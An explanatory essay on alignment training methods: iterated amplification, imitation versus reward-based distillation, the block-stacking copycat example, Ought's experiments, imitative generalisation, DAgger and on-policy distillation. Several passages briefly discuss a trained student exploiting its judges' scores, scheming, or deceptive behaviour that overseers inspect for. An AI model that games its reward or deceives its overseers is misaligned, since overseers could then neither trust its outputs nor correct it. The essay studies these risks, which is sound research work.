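Mistakes can build up from level to level. If X is right about sixth powers 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, both replies will be right only about 90% of the time, and the answer for σ¹³ will usually be wrong in the remaining cases. Christiano and colleagues found that at every level X was a little less accurate than the team it was copying, and the team at the next level was a little less accurate still. The losses stay small as long as X is close to perfect on the lower levels.

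The human's standards reach the student through rules like these two. Nobody told X what a correct power of a permutation is.

The experiments can't show whether people have equally good rules for transit systems. All five problems break down into smaller problems of much the same kind, and the researchers trained a new model for each of the five. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion the program might ask came up reasonably often, which is hard to arrange when a person can ask anything. They described the work only as a first step and expected many important applications to use a learned reward anyway.

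### Do copying and reward training end in the same place?

The researcher William Saunders (William_S) argued in 2019 that choosing between imitation and reward makes no difference in principle, because with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both lead the student to the answer the team would score most highly. If he is right, copying offers no protection from a flawed score.

The reward version of his argument uses the REINFORCE update. In the imitation version, the process starts with the student's current answer, samples other answers, asks the team how good each one is, and keeps the best found so far. Training then makes the student more likely to give that answer. With enough samples, the process finds the best possible answer, so the student learns to give the same answer as it would with REINFORCE.

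The mathematics is fine, but Dai and Shah thought he had described something other than imitation. Dai asked why anyone would want the highest-scoring answer. A team might search only a little, perhaps for safety reasons, and give an answer that isn't the best by its own scoring. An imitator should then give that answer too. Shah pointed out that replacing the team's score with any other reward would give an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, a mixture of random search and gradient steps.

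In the earlier case, the team's own answer would score 0.90 and some strange answer would score 0.99. Saunders's procedure eventually finds the strange answer and trains the student to give it. Plain copying trains the student to give the team's own answer, and nobody finds out how the strange one would have scored.

Saunders replied that the human in his version "is allowed to do anything they want", which includes searching through possible answers for the one with the highest score. A student that faithfully copies such a human will give the answers the search turned up. One could tell the human to search only a little, but he thought this might be hard to do without making the system less capable, and somebody would still have to work out how much searching is safe.

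This reply is stronger than it may seem, because even very mild searching can spread a flaw. Suppose the person answers each question by getting two answers from copies of the student and passing on the better-looking one. Suppose also that one student answer in a million has a flaw that makes it look better than any good answer. The team then passes on a flawed answer about two times in a million, since either of the two answers could be flawed. A student that copies the team perfectly will give flawed answers at that same rate, so in the next round the team passes one on about four times in a million. After 20 rounds, about 65% of answers are flawed, even though every round of training is pure imitation and the student matches its teacher perfectly.

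Even the 2018 experiments contain a small search of this kind. In the shortest-path task, the program often has two candidates for the first step of a route. It queries X for the distance to each and returns the closer one. This caused no problems, and distance in a network is well defined, but the student, X, was copying a teacher that chose between candidates using X's own estimates.

So Saunders's claim holds for teachers that search for high scores, but not for cross-entropy training in general. Copying keeps the reward out of the distillation step, but it can't stop the teacher from using one, as in the earlier AlphaGo Zero example. Whether the people on the team can do good work without picking the best-looking answer is a separate question.

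Part of the disagreement was also about the term "imitation learning". Shah had used it both for the aim of behaving like the teacher and for the specific method of training on question-answer pairs. Christiano said he normally has other methods in mind, such as inferring a reward from the teacher's behaviour and training on that. These methods train the student to match the teacher but use a learned reward to do so, so imitation does not necessarily avoid rewards.

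Saunders saw practical differences between imitation and reward training outside the ideal limit. If human examples give the student a good start, imitation could learn faster, because the student doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error. The student's behaviour might also be less surprising, since it uses only methods that people demonstrated. Reward training could do better where the human examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly. He was most optimistic about using both, depending on the situation.

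### Hubinger's case for copying

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger starts by considering what each method would produce if training worked perfectly. Imitation would produce HCH, a huge tree of people who consult one another. HCH consists entirely of people whom the designers choose and can tell how to work. If the instructions are good, all the effort to find clever solutions should come from human thinking. Hubinger doesn't claim that HCH is certain to be safe, since the people in it could make mistakes or act badly.

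Training for approval leads to a different tree, in which each model gives the answers that a person advised by the previous model would most approve of. Showing that this tree is safe would require understanding what many different approval-maximising models do, and each could be exploiting the judgement of the person whose approval it maximises. Hubinger thinks such a guarantee would be quite difficult to produce.

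There is one exception. Suppose the person writes an answer before seeing the student's, and "approval" means only how close the two are. The ideal limit is then HCH again, even though the training uses a score. The important thing is whether the score measures distance from the teacher or quality. (In practice a person does the comparing, and a persuasive answer might influence that too.)

 

No finite student reaches either limit. A real student resembles its teacher mainly on questions like those it trained on, and even there it could give the same answers for different reasons. Hubinger therefore proposes that, besides training the student to imitate its teacher, the team inspect it for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour each time training moves on to a new target.

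Copying could also make the student less capable. If some problems need an insight that no tree of people can reproduce, a student that approximates HCH won't solve them. Judging is often easier than doing, so a model trained for approval might come up with ideas that people would never have had but can recognise as good. It might equally come up with ideas that only sound good. Hubinger adds that if those ideas take a long time to fail, approval training could look better than it is. He expects imitation of human language to be competitive for work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

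Saunders's objection also applies to Hubinger's safety argument, which depends on instructions that stop people from running dangerous searches. The stricter those instructions are, the fewer problems the tree may be able to solve.

### Book summaries

The largest early test with real people came from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, far less than a book, so they cut each book into sections and had the model summarise each one. They then joined several summaries together, had the model summarise those, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

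The people who provided the training data worked in the same way. They wrote or compared summaries of short passages, including passages made up of the model's own earlier summaries, and didn't have to read the book. This is a simple form of amplification, with a fixed rule for splitting the task. A training example from someone who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

Wu and colleagues compared imitation with reward training. They trained some models to reproduce summaries that people had written, and others to score well on a reward model built from people's choices between two summaries, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

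For the main test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Reward training did significantly better than imitation with the 175-billion-parameter model, and the gap was smaller with the 6-billion-parameter model. Over 5% of the best large model's summaries got a 6, but on average its summaries were still much worse than human ones. In the best-rated summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, for example, the reward-trained model covered the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the killing of Osama bin Laden, while the imitation model devoted two sentences to a woman called Laura and her breast cancer.

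That comparison was not entirely fair, because the reward-trained models had used more data, so Wu and colleagues ran a more careful comparison with the smaller model on single passages. A reward-trained model using 5,000 human-written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as an imitation model trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, the reward-trained model clearly beat an imitation model trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect as written summaries, so the better result took about a third less human time.

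This result is evidence against copying, at least where people have to write every example. It is also somewhat reassuring about the reward, because the people who rated the finished summaries had read the books and still preferred the reward-trained model. If that model had learned to exploit judges who saw only short passages, the gains from reward training outweighed the harm. But the training included a penalty for drift, and GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, so the result doesn't show what happens when a strong student trains hard against the same judges.

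The cost of human examples may also matter less in the full scheme. In the 2018 design, people show only how to split questions and combine answers, and H′ then produces the student's training data. Wu and colleagues instead had people label tasks at every level of the tree, and they left out the last step of distillation, which would have trained one model to go straight from a book to its summary. That step would have needed a model that could read a whole book at once, and it would have saved little computation, since most of the computation went into summarising the original text.

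### Copying the result of slow reasoning

A later experiment at Meta tested this missing step, though without people on the team. Language models often give better answers if they first write out intermediate steps. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call such methods "System 2", after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking, and a direct answer "System 1". They tried to train a model to give the better answers without writing the steps.

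According to a Chinese-language summary on Chaitin's website, the researchers ran a slow method on questions with no answers attached. If a question had a single right answer, they ran the method several times and kept the result only if it was consistent enough. They then trained the model to give the final answer straight away. One of the four methods they tested was Branch-Solve-Merge, which splits a task into parts, works on each and combines the results, much like the team in amplification.

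The student often matched the slow method with a small fraction of the computation, and sometimes did better. The filter may explain how the student can outperform the method it copies. If the slow method gives different answers on different runs, discarding the inconsistent cases leaves cleaner examples than the method produces on average. The filter selects answers without anyone judging their quality, so it also keeps any mistake the method makes every time.

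The approach worked for ignoring biased opinions or irrelevant information in a question, for some reasoning tasks in which the model first rephrases the question, and for grading other models' answers. It did not work for complex mathematical reasoning, where the student could not learn to skip the written steps. The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* reports that failure in its headline. The models are now two years old, so the result doesn't show which problems a current model can solve in one step.

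### Tests of the full loop since 2025

In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of only one paper that had implemented iterated amplification, by Christiano and colleagues. Still, no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people work with copies of a modern language model, trained a student to copy the team's answers, and then added copies of the student to the team for another round. No recent study seems to have compared imitation with reward within such a loop.

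Some companies and researchers use the name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Deep Cogito's model card for *Cogito v1 preview*, for example, gives it as the training method. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the company lets a model use extra computation to find better solutions, then distils the improved reasoning into the same model and repeats. This loop is close to AlphaGo Zero's, with extra thinking time in place of the person and helpers. For the next version, AI News' *Deep Cogito v2* reports reasoning chains 60% shorter than those of the rival model DeepSeek R1. The shorter chains suggest that distillation saved some work, but they aren't evidence that a person's standards would survive many rounds of copying.

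*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline for a model that uses software tools. The training data includes 5 million synthetic examples from a DeepSeek model. In a later stage, the student learns to produce a corrected answer from a failed attempt and a critique. The loss is cross-entropy, so this is imitation. But the better behaviour comes from a separate, more capable teacher, whereas in iterated amplification it has to come from a person working with copies of the student.

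## What if the student cannot copy its teacher?

Copying keeps a student close to its teacher only if the student is able to copy. In iterated amplification, copying gets harder with every round, because the team gains better helpers while the student remains a single model that must answer quickly. If the student's size stays the same, the team will eventually give answers that no setting of the student's parameters can reproduce. Copying can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as too little training data or a training run that gets stuck.

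A student's failure to match its teacher can be harmless. AlphaGo Zero's network finished training far weaker than the search it learned from, but it still played strong Go. Christiano worries that a student that can't match its teacher may do something much worse than the same job done less well.

### The copycat and the blocks

In the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do if they were operating it by remote control, and then does it. The appeal is that a perfect copycat won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. People may be bad at steering a robot by hand, but another AI system can help them produce the examples the copycat learns from, which is the idea behind amplification.

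Problems arise when the student can't copy its teacher exactly. Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person builds the stack in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't move that fast. It can build the stack in ten seconds, or knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

The robot should stack slowly, but the person never does that. A robot that always stacks slowly therefore never matches the person, while one that always fails matches the person in 5% of trials. Suppose a judge watches one trial, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, and guesses whose it was. The judge will always be right if the robot always stacks slowly, but only 97.5% of the time if it always fails, because the person sometimes fails too.

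KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q, gives a similar result:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over everything that might happen. With the robot as P and the person as Q, constant failure gives ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. Any chance of slow stacking, however small, makes the result infinite, because the person's probability of doing it is zero. (On-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own outputs, often uses this order.)

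With the person as P, every robot gets an infinite result, because none of them can stack in three seconds. To get a finite number, suppose the robot can manage a fast stack at most 1% of the time. If it fails a fraction f of the time, then

KL(human, robot) = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.01) + 0.05 ln(0.05/f)

The first term stays at 4.33. The second term gets smaller as f grows, so the best available copy fails in the remaining 99% of trials.

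| What the robot does | KL(human, robot) |
|---|---|
| Stacks fast 1% of the time, fails 99% | 4.18 |
| Stacks fast 1%, slowly 94%, fails 5% | 4.33 |
| Stacks fast 1%, slowly 98%, fails 1% | 4.41 |

The most useful of these robots scores worst on KL(human, robot). The cross-entropy loss used in ordinary imitation differs from this divergence only by a constant, so it ranks the robots in the same order.

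Training's push towards failure is fairly weak, though. Moving from the second row to the first lowers the divergence by only 0.15, while raising the rate of fast stacking from 1% to 2% would lower it by 0.66. As long as the robot can still get better at what the person does, improving lowers the divergence more than failing does. The problem becomes serious once the robot stops improving, which is what Christiano expects when the teacher is an amplified team.

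The same thing could happen with questions and answers. In the 2018 experiments, the program could answer "?" when it was stuck. Suppose a team does this for 5% of questions, and a student that is too weak to work out the rest divides the other 95% of its probability evenly among 64 possible answers. Each of those gets about 1.5%, so "?" is the student's most likely answer to everything. A rough but useful answer would get no credit if the team never gives one. (The students in those experiments matched their teachers too closely for this to come up.)

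Christiano concluded that there is no guarantee a real copycat "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that people shouldn't even want that guarantee, since slow stacking would violate it. The obvious response is to go back to maximisation, either by inferring a reward from the person's behaviour or by having a rater score how well each action reproduces what the person intended. He called this the only response anyone really understood at the time, but thought it was also worth trying to fix direct imitation.

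A reply under *Just Imitate Humans?* objects that an imitator will still learn everything a human can do that is within its abilities, and that wanting it to simply solve the task is just wishing for safe artificial general intelligence. The first point doesn't help much here, because failing is one of the things the robot can learn. The second is fairer, because the person never demonstrated slow stacking and the robot therefore needs some other information to learn that a slow stack is better than a collapsed one.

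### Making the copy easier

One way to supply that information is to use a more forgiving measure of distance, such as the Wasserstein metric. This is the least total change needed to turn one pattern of behaviour into another, given the distance between each pair of outcomes. Suppose the distance between a fast stack and a slow one is 1, and the distance between a failure and either kind of stack is 10. A robot that always fails is 9.5 from the person. One that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% is 0.95 away, which is the closest a slow robot can get.

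This works for blocks because the penalties are easy to choose. They are harder to choose for written answers, since two transit plans can differ by one word and recommend opposite things. Choosing good penalties takes much of the same work as specifying a reward. This approach is still somewhat safer than scoring quality directly, because no behaviour can score better than a perfect copy of the teacher.

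Christiano's own fix changes the teacher's behaviour. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, he describes a game with three players. Hugh is a person who can do the task, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a second system that guesses which of them produced a piece of work. Eva gets 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur gets the opposite. Hugh must always achieve the task, but otherwise he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.

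In the block-stacking example, Eva soon learns that fast stacks come from Hugh. Hugh finds this out and slows down to ten seconds. Arthur can now best pass as Hugh by stacking slowly, and constant failure would give Arthur away.

No part of the training rewards Arthur for good results in the world. Hugh alone works out how to achieve the task, and training adjusts the two AI systems only to do well at the guessing game. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But he has to assume that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. If Eva can't recognise a good transit plan, Arthur could learn to imitate the style of Hugh's plans without their quality.

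The method is also limited to teaching what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection contains no way to move. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star but the AI player can't learn to. Eva may learn the rule that any player who collects a star is human, and an AI player trained to satisfy this rule may chase stars and score very few points. If the human stops collecting stars, the AI player has a better example to copy, but the example no longer includes that skill. Further rounds of amplification would have to make up for such losses, and Christiano was unsure how often that would work.

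In practice, Hugh also needs to understand what Eva has learned, perhaps by trial and error or from Eva's explanations, and may need AI assistants to find a way of working that looks like Arthur's. Work on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to fool another, suggests that Arthur and Eva have to stay about equally strong. The reply under *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests that the scheme may get "the worst of both worlds", or at least do no better than imitation. It clearly does better in the blocks example, but the criticism seems reasonable when applied to the scheme's general capability, since the result can be weaker than both Hugh and Arthur.

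Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its work as a teacher does for a child. The overseer would raise the difficulty until the student stopped learning well, lower it, then test whether the student could learn a different improvement. For the blocks, this might mean trying three seconds, then six, then ten.

The 2018 experiments did something a little like this by making the problems bigger only as the student improved, but they did not adjust the teacher's method. Dai's teacher would have to find methods that the student can learn and that still give good answers, and the student's learning curve shows only whether it can learn them. Christiano had not replied to the suggestion when Dai described it in 2020, and no one seems to have pursued it since.

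### Ought changes direction

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, was testing whether people can break hard thinking into small pieces. Until early 2019, its participants split a task into easier tasks, passed those on, and combined the results, which Ought called factored generation. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, which splits up the judging of answers. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant now decided whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, compared the old setup to amplification with imitation and the new one to amplification with reinforcement learning.

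Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for the change. One is that, as with the blocks, a demonstration shows the intended behaviour, but if the student can't reproduce it exactly, somebody still needs a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. Factored evaluation provides this. Ought also didn't want to rebuild abilities that experts or trained AI systems already had, and it thought that judging a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

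The remaining reason was that factored generation needed extremely large trees of work for any interesting task. Ought could shrink a tree by letting experts answer whole branches and having an adversary choose which branches to check, but that was already close to factored evaluation.

Dai later summarised an email discussion from September 2019 about the same question. Christiano's reason was the capacity problem. Once the overseer outgrows the student, getting as close as possible to HCH won't give good results without a sophisticated idea of what "close" means. William Saunders had a more practical reason. Reward-based versions are easier to test on people because the trees are smaller and human experts can see all the relevant material. Saunders still leaned towards using imitation wherever possible. He also believed that training on approval could be safe, but admitted that he owed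 Dai a fuller argument. He had joined Ought in May 2019, after the switch, so his reasons support the decision but don't explain why Ought made it.

The new experiments tested whether a judge with little information could supervise experts with more. The judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one, another judge chose between the experts' replies in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except quotations and their location in the text.

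By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Participants made avoidable mistakes and didn't develop good strategies just by playing. The trees also got large again. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a final answer. In another experiment, each participant saw only one step of a short argument about a film review. This exposed some false arguments, but participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid.

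Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. The experiments tested judging and did not compare a student trained on rewards with one trained by imitation, so they are not evidence that reward-based distillation works better. They do suggest that splitting up the judging is also hard.

### What would reinforcement learning add?

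Looking back at an earlier presentation, Stuhlmüller wrote that he would now describe distillation in terms of reinforcement learning, because "ultimately you probably need RL to be competitive". Here "competitive" means about as capable and cheap as a system built without the safety constraints. Dai's earlier question of what reinforcement learning adds when the overseer can already demonstrate the task remains open.

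The student may be unable to follow the teacher's demonstration. Christiano also describes the opposite problem, in which the student has learned something its teacher doesn't know, such as that an action works even though nobody can say why. A teacher that acts only on reasons it understands will never demonstrate that action, so a student that copies the teacher won't learn to use it.

Dai asked why the overseer couldn't notice that the action works. He guessed that the student has an advantage because training builds up its knowledge over many examples, while the overseer starts from the same knowledge each time. He suggested that the overseer might look at the student's training data. Christiano agreed that it could look for patterns there, but saw no guarantee that its explicit methods would find everything the student had learned.

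Christiano also thought an overseer needed the rule that what has worked before will probably work again. Dai pointed out that this rule can mislead a person acting alone. Suppose someone tries many ways to protect a computer network, and one of them happens to make the attack detector falsely report that nothing is wrong. They would then use that method more. Imitation has this problem too, because a student that copies this person would copy the mistake.

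They also disagreed about efficiency. Christiano argued that training ten times more slowly could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how much reinforcement learning adds. Dai wondered whether training against such a computationally demanding overseer would produce a competitive agent. The student would have to use part of its capacity to predict a complicated overseer, which would leave it less capacity for finding good actions than a rival trained on a simple reward.

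Dai thought the problems with imitation were less serious and easier to solve than reward hacking. Christiano replied that people have to fix the overseer's flaws anyway, because a competitive system needs to search for high-scoring actions during use. Dai thought this was safer than searching during training, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many options to consider and which to avoid, whereas designers have to set the limits on training in advance.

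Dai's distinction matters, but the risk remains because even a teacher that only chooses between two answers can spread a rare flaw over many rounds. OpenAI's book summary results give some support to Christiano's view on performance. But people had to write the examples in that work, so the results don't show what reward training would add to imitation of a strong amplified team.

### Imitative generalisation

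In 2020, Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way for the teacher to gain the student's knowledge so that the student would lose less performance by copying the teacher. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The idea is to search for a body of knowledge that people can read and that explains the data well, then train a model to copy people who have that knowledge.

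Barnes uses the example of sorting photos of dogs by breed. The people who label photos know about dogs in general but can't recognise every breed. They have one set of photos with correct labels, in which every husky happens to be on snow. They need to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary image classifier might learn that a lot of white in the lower half of the photo means "husky", which works perfectly on the first set and fails on the second.

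Imitative generalisation searches instead for a written guide, z, to the breeds. One model learns to predict how plausible people find a guide before they see the data. Another learns to predict how likely people would think a label is, given the photo and the guide. The search looks for the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The first term is the guide's plausibility. The second adds up how strongly a person who trusted the guide would expect the correct label y for each photo x in the first set.

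Suppose one guide describes a husky as a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another says to look for snow. Both fit the first set of photos equally well, with a second term of −10. If people give the first guide a prior probability of one in a thousand and the second one in a million, the totals are about −16.9 and −23.8, so the search selects the sensible guide. Enough data can reverse this. Twelve more photos would put the snow guide ahead if it gave each correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other guide gave it 0.5.

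After the search, people read the winning guide and use it to label a random sample from the second set of photos. A model learns to copy those labels and then labels the rest of the set. The model therefore never has to generalise from snow to grass, because people have already done so with the guide's help. Jonathan Uesato, another researcher, described the method as a way to extend direct oversight to information the overseer couldn't otherwise reach.

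Imitative generalisation still uses maximisation, but applies it to the guide instead of the student's answers. Part of the guide's score comes from labels that are already correct, which gives it a firmer basis than an overseer's opinion alone. The plausibility part is a prediction of human judgement, and a search could find a guide for which that prediction is too high. Barnes would keep collecting new human judgements of the current guide and retraining the models during the search. That should catch errors in the models' predictions, but not a guide that misleads the people themselves. She also doesn't expect people to give reliable probabilities, so she would have them compare two guides at a time and train the models on those comparisons as a "reward signal".

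Searching for a written guide might be very difficult because a long text has no gradient to follow, though people could suggest guides and a model could learn to imitate how they explore. Some knowledge may not fit into words. For example, it is hard to imagine a written guide that lets a person predict how proteins fold as well as a trained network can. If the guide is too long for one person to read, a team with AI helpers could find the relevant parts, which would reintroduce amplification.

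Barnes also considers using a neural network with written notes as the guide. A note might say that a certain neuron detects dog ears. The notes have to be true, but a note calling the snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the first set of photos just as well as the correct one. People would hopefully find this note implausible once they saw that ears, tail and coat had no effect on the detector. Nobody knows whether notes like these could give people everything a large network has learned.

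The method also doesn't solve the problem with the blocks. It helps when the student knows more than the teacher, but its final step still needs a student that can copy people well. Barnes notes that if the student can't, its behaviour on new cases will depend on both the people's abilities and its own.

Barnes calls imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". In later comments on the original idea, Christiano wrote that a guide good enough to be competitive would probably have to look a lot like a neural network's weights. Finding one that people could reason with seemed really hard to him, and he thought the proposal might in some sense just restate the original problem.

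## Can the teacher correct the student's own attempts without scoring them?

A student that can copy each step of its teacher's work may still go wrong when it works alone. In plain copying, it trains on answers that the teacher wrote from beginning to end, but when it writes an answer itself, it has to continue from its own words. If it makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation, the third line starts from a position that none of its examples covered, because the teacher didn't make that mistake. Another error is then more likely, and the errors compound.

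One remedy is to let the student make its own attempt, mistakes included, and then have the teacher show what it would do from there. The teacher still only demonstrates, so it never has to score the attempt.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this idea into an algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. One of their tests was steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart. In the first round, a person steers, and the student learns to predict the steering from the picture on the screen. In the second round, the student steers, and the person records how they would have steered at each moment. The student then trains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the student keeps drifting towards the edge of the road, the training data soon includes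 examples of how to steer back.

The benefit shows up in the guarantees that Ross and colleagues prove. Suppose a task has T steps, each step can cost between 0 and 1, and the student picks a different action from the teacher with probability ε. Compared with the teacher, the student's extra cost over the whole task is at most

T²ε for plain copying

uTε + a constant for DAgger

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards.

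With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the first limit is 100, which guarantees nothing, since even a student that fails at every step stays within it. If u is 1, the second limit is 1 plus the constant. Plain copying won't always do as badly as its limit allows. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the student has to predict a sequence from its own previous outputs, and their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. That is still very bad for a student that errs only once in 100 steps when given the correct previous output.

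DAgger's guarantee has three conditions. First, the teacher must be able to recover from the student's mistakes. If the car can go over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage over plain copying. Second, the student must be able to learn what the teacher would do in the situations the student itself reaches. The two limits use different versions of ε, one for the teacher's situations and one for the student's, and the second may be larger because the student's situations are messier. A student that is too weak, like the block-stacking robot, gets little help. Third, the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT.

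The first condition looks fairly easy for an amplified team to meet in written work. A person who receives a half-finished answer that contains a mistake can usually write "that step was wrong" and carry on from there.

### On-policy distillation

The language-model version of this idea is on-policy distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the basic loop. The student writes a response, and a teacher model gives a probability for each possible next token at every point in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those points. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, and the student still gets guidance after a mistaken line.

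Researchers often measure the gap with KL(student, teacher). This choice has a surprising consequence, and the derivation is short. Let p(y) be the probability that the student writes the answer y, and q(y) the probability that the teacher would write it. The quantity to reduce is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) [log p(y) − log q(y)]

A small change in the student's parameters alters this in two ways, by changing how often each answer comes up and by changing the logarithm of its probability:

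∇KL = Σ ∇p(y) [log p(y) − log q(y)] + Σ p(y) ∇log p(y)

The second sum equals Σ ∇p(y), which is zero because probabilities always add up to one. In the first sum, ∇p(y) is the same as p(y) ∇log p(y), so the sum is an average over answers that the student writes. To reduce the divergence, training therefore moves the parameters along the average of

[log q(y) − log p(y)] ∇log p(y)

This is the REINFORCE update from reward-based distillation, with log q(y) − log p(y) in place of the team's score. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same gradient and splits it into one term per token. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the reward for that token is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student gives it 0.5, the reward is about −2.30.

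So the method still uses reinforcement learning, but nobody has to specify what a good answer is. Unlike an ordinary score, the reward for an answer falls as the student gives that answer more often. In the earlier calculation, a fixed score kept raising the probability of a one-in-a-million bad answer until it dominated. Here, if the teacher writes that answer one time in a million and the student has come to write it one time in a thousand, the reward is ln(0.001), about −6.9, and training makes the answer less likely again.

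That protection depends on the −log p(y) part. Without it, the student would do best by always giving the teacher's single most likely answer. Song and Zheng describe G-OPD, a method that puts an adjustable weight on how far the teacher departs from a third, reference model. With a weight of 1 the student copies the teacher, and raising the weight shifts it from copying towards maximising, so that it goes beyond the teacher in the same direction. Going a little further helped in maths and programming, but going too far lowered performance and lengthened the answers.

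In principle, each token's reward should include all the disagreements that follow it, since an early choice affects everything after it. Most implementations take a shortcut and count only the disagreement at the token itself. Fu and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the upper limit on the update's noise (its variance) grows with the square of the answer's length with this shortcut, and with the fourth power without it. If answers become ten times as long, the limit grows 100-fold with the shortcut and 10,000-fold without it.

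### A teacher that has read the feedback

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, and a developer training the best available model doesn't have one. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the same model as the teacher but gives it extra information in its prompt.

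In one example, the user asks for a program that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The researchers then add the feedback to the prompt and compute how likely the model now finds each token of its original program. Most of the probabilities hardly change, but the token that makes the range end at n becomes less likely. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the feedback towards those it gives with the feedback, so the correction applies mainly to the mistaken token and nobody has to rewrite the program.

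The main comparison is with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a model attempts each question several times and learns from which attempts beat the group's average. On 131 competition problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. The programs had to pass hidden tests, half of which were never used for feedback, so the model wasn't just learning to pass the tests used in training.

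SDPO can also work when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". If one attempt at a question succeeds, SDPO adds it to the teacher's input when the teacher processes the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, SDPO reached an overall accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were less than a third as long on average. On biology questions, however, GRPO scored about three points higher with both models tested.

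Hübotter and colleagues also compared kinds of feedback on the programming problems:

| What the teacher sees | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test output, such as error messages | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt, if there is one | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the test output to a successful attempt barely changed the teacher's own accuracy but improved the student's by nearly six points. A teacher's test scores are therefore a poor guide to how well it teaches. The student also ended up more accurate than its teacher had been at the start, which matters for any loop meant to keep improving.

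SDPO relies on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

### Better on average is not enough

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that a step that reduces KL(student, teacher) can make the student worse, even when the teacher is better than the student.

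They describe a case with three possible answers, one excellent, one mediocre and one bad. The figures below illustrate it. Moving the student a tenth of the way towards the teacher gives different results depending on the loss.

| | Excellent (worth 1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.450 |
| Teacher | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.605 |
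| Student after a KL(student, teacher) step | 15% | 58% | 27% | 0.440 |
| Student after a cross-entropy step | 15% | 63% | 22% | 0.466 |

The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the first kind of step penalises that answer heavily. Too much of the probability it loses goes to the bad answer. A cross-entropy step mixes a little of the teacher's answer distribution into the student's, so it helps whenever the teacher is better on average.

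In this example the damage is temporary, because a student that keeps training eventually matches the teacher and reaches 0.605. The dip matters more when training stops early or the student can't fully match the teacher, which is the situation Christiano expected with an amplified teacher.

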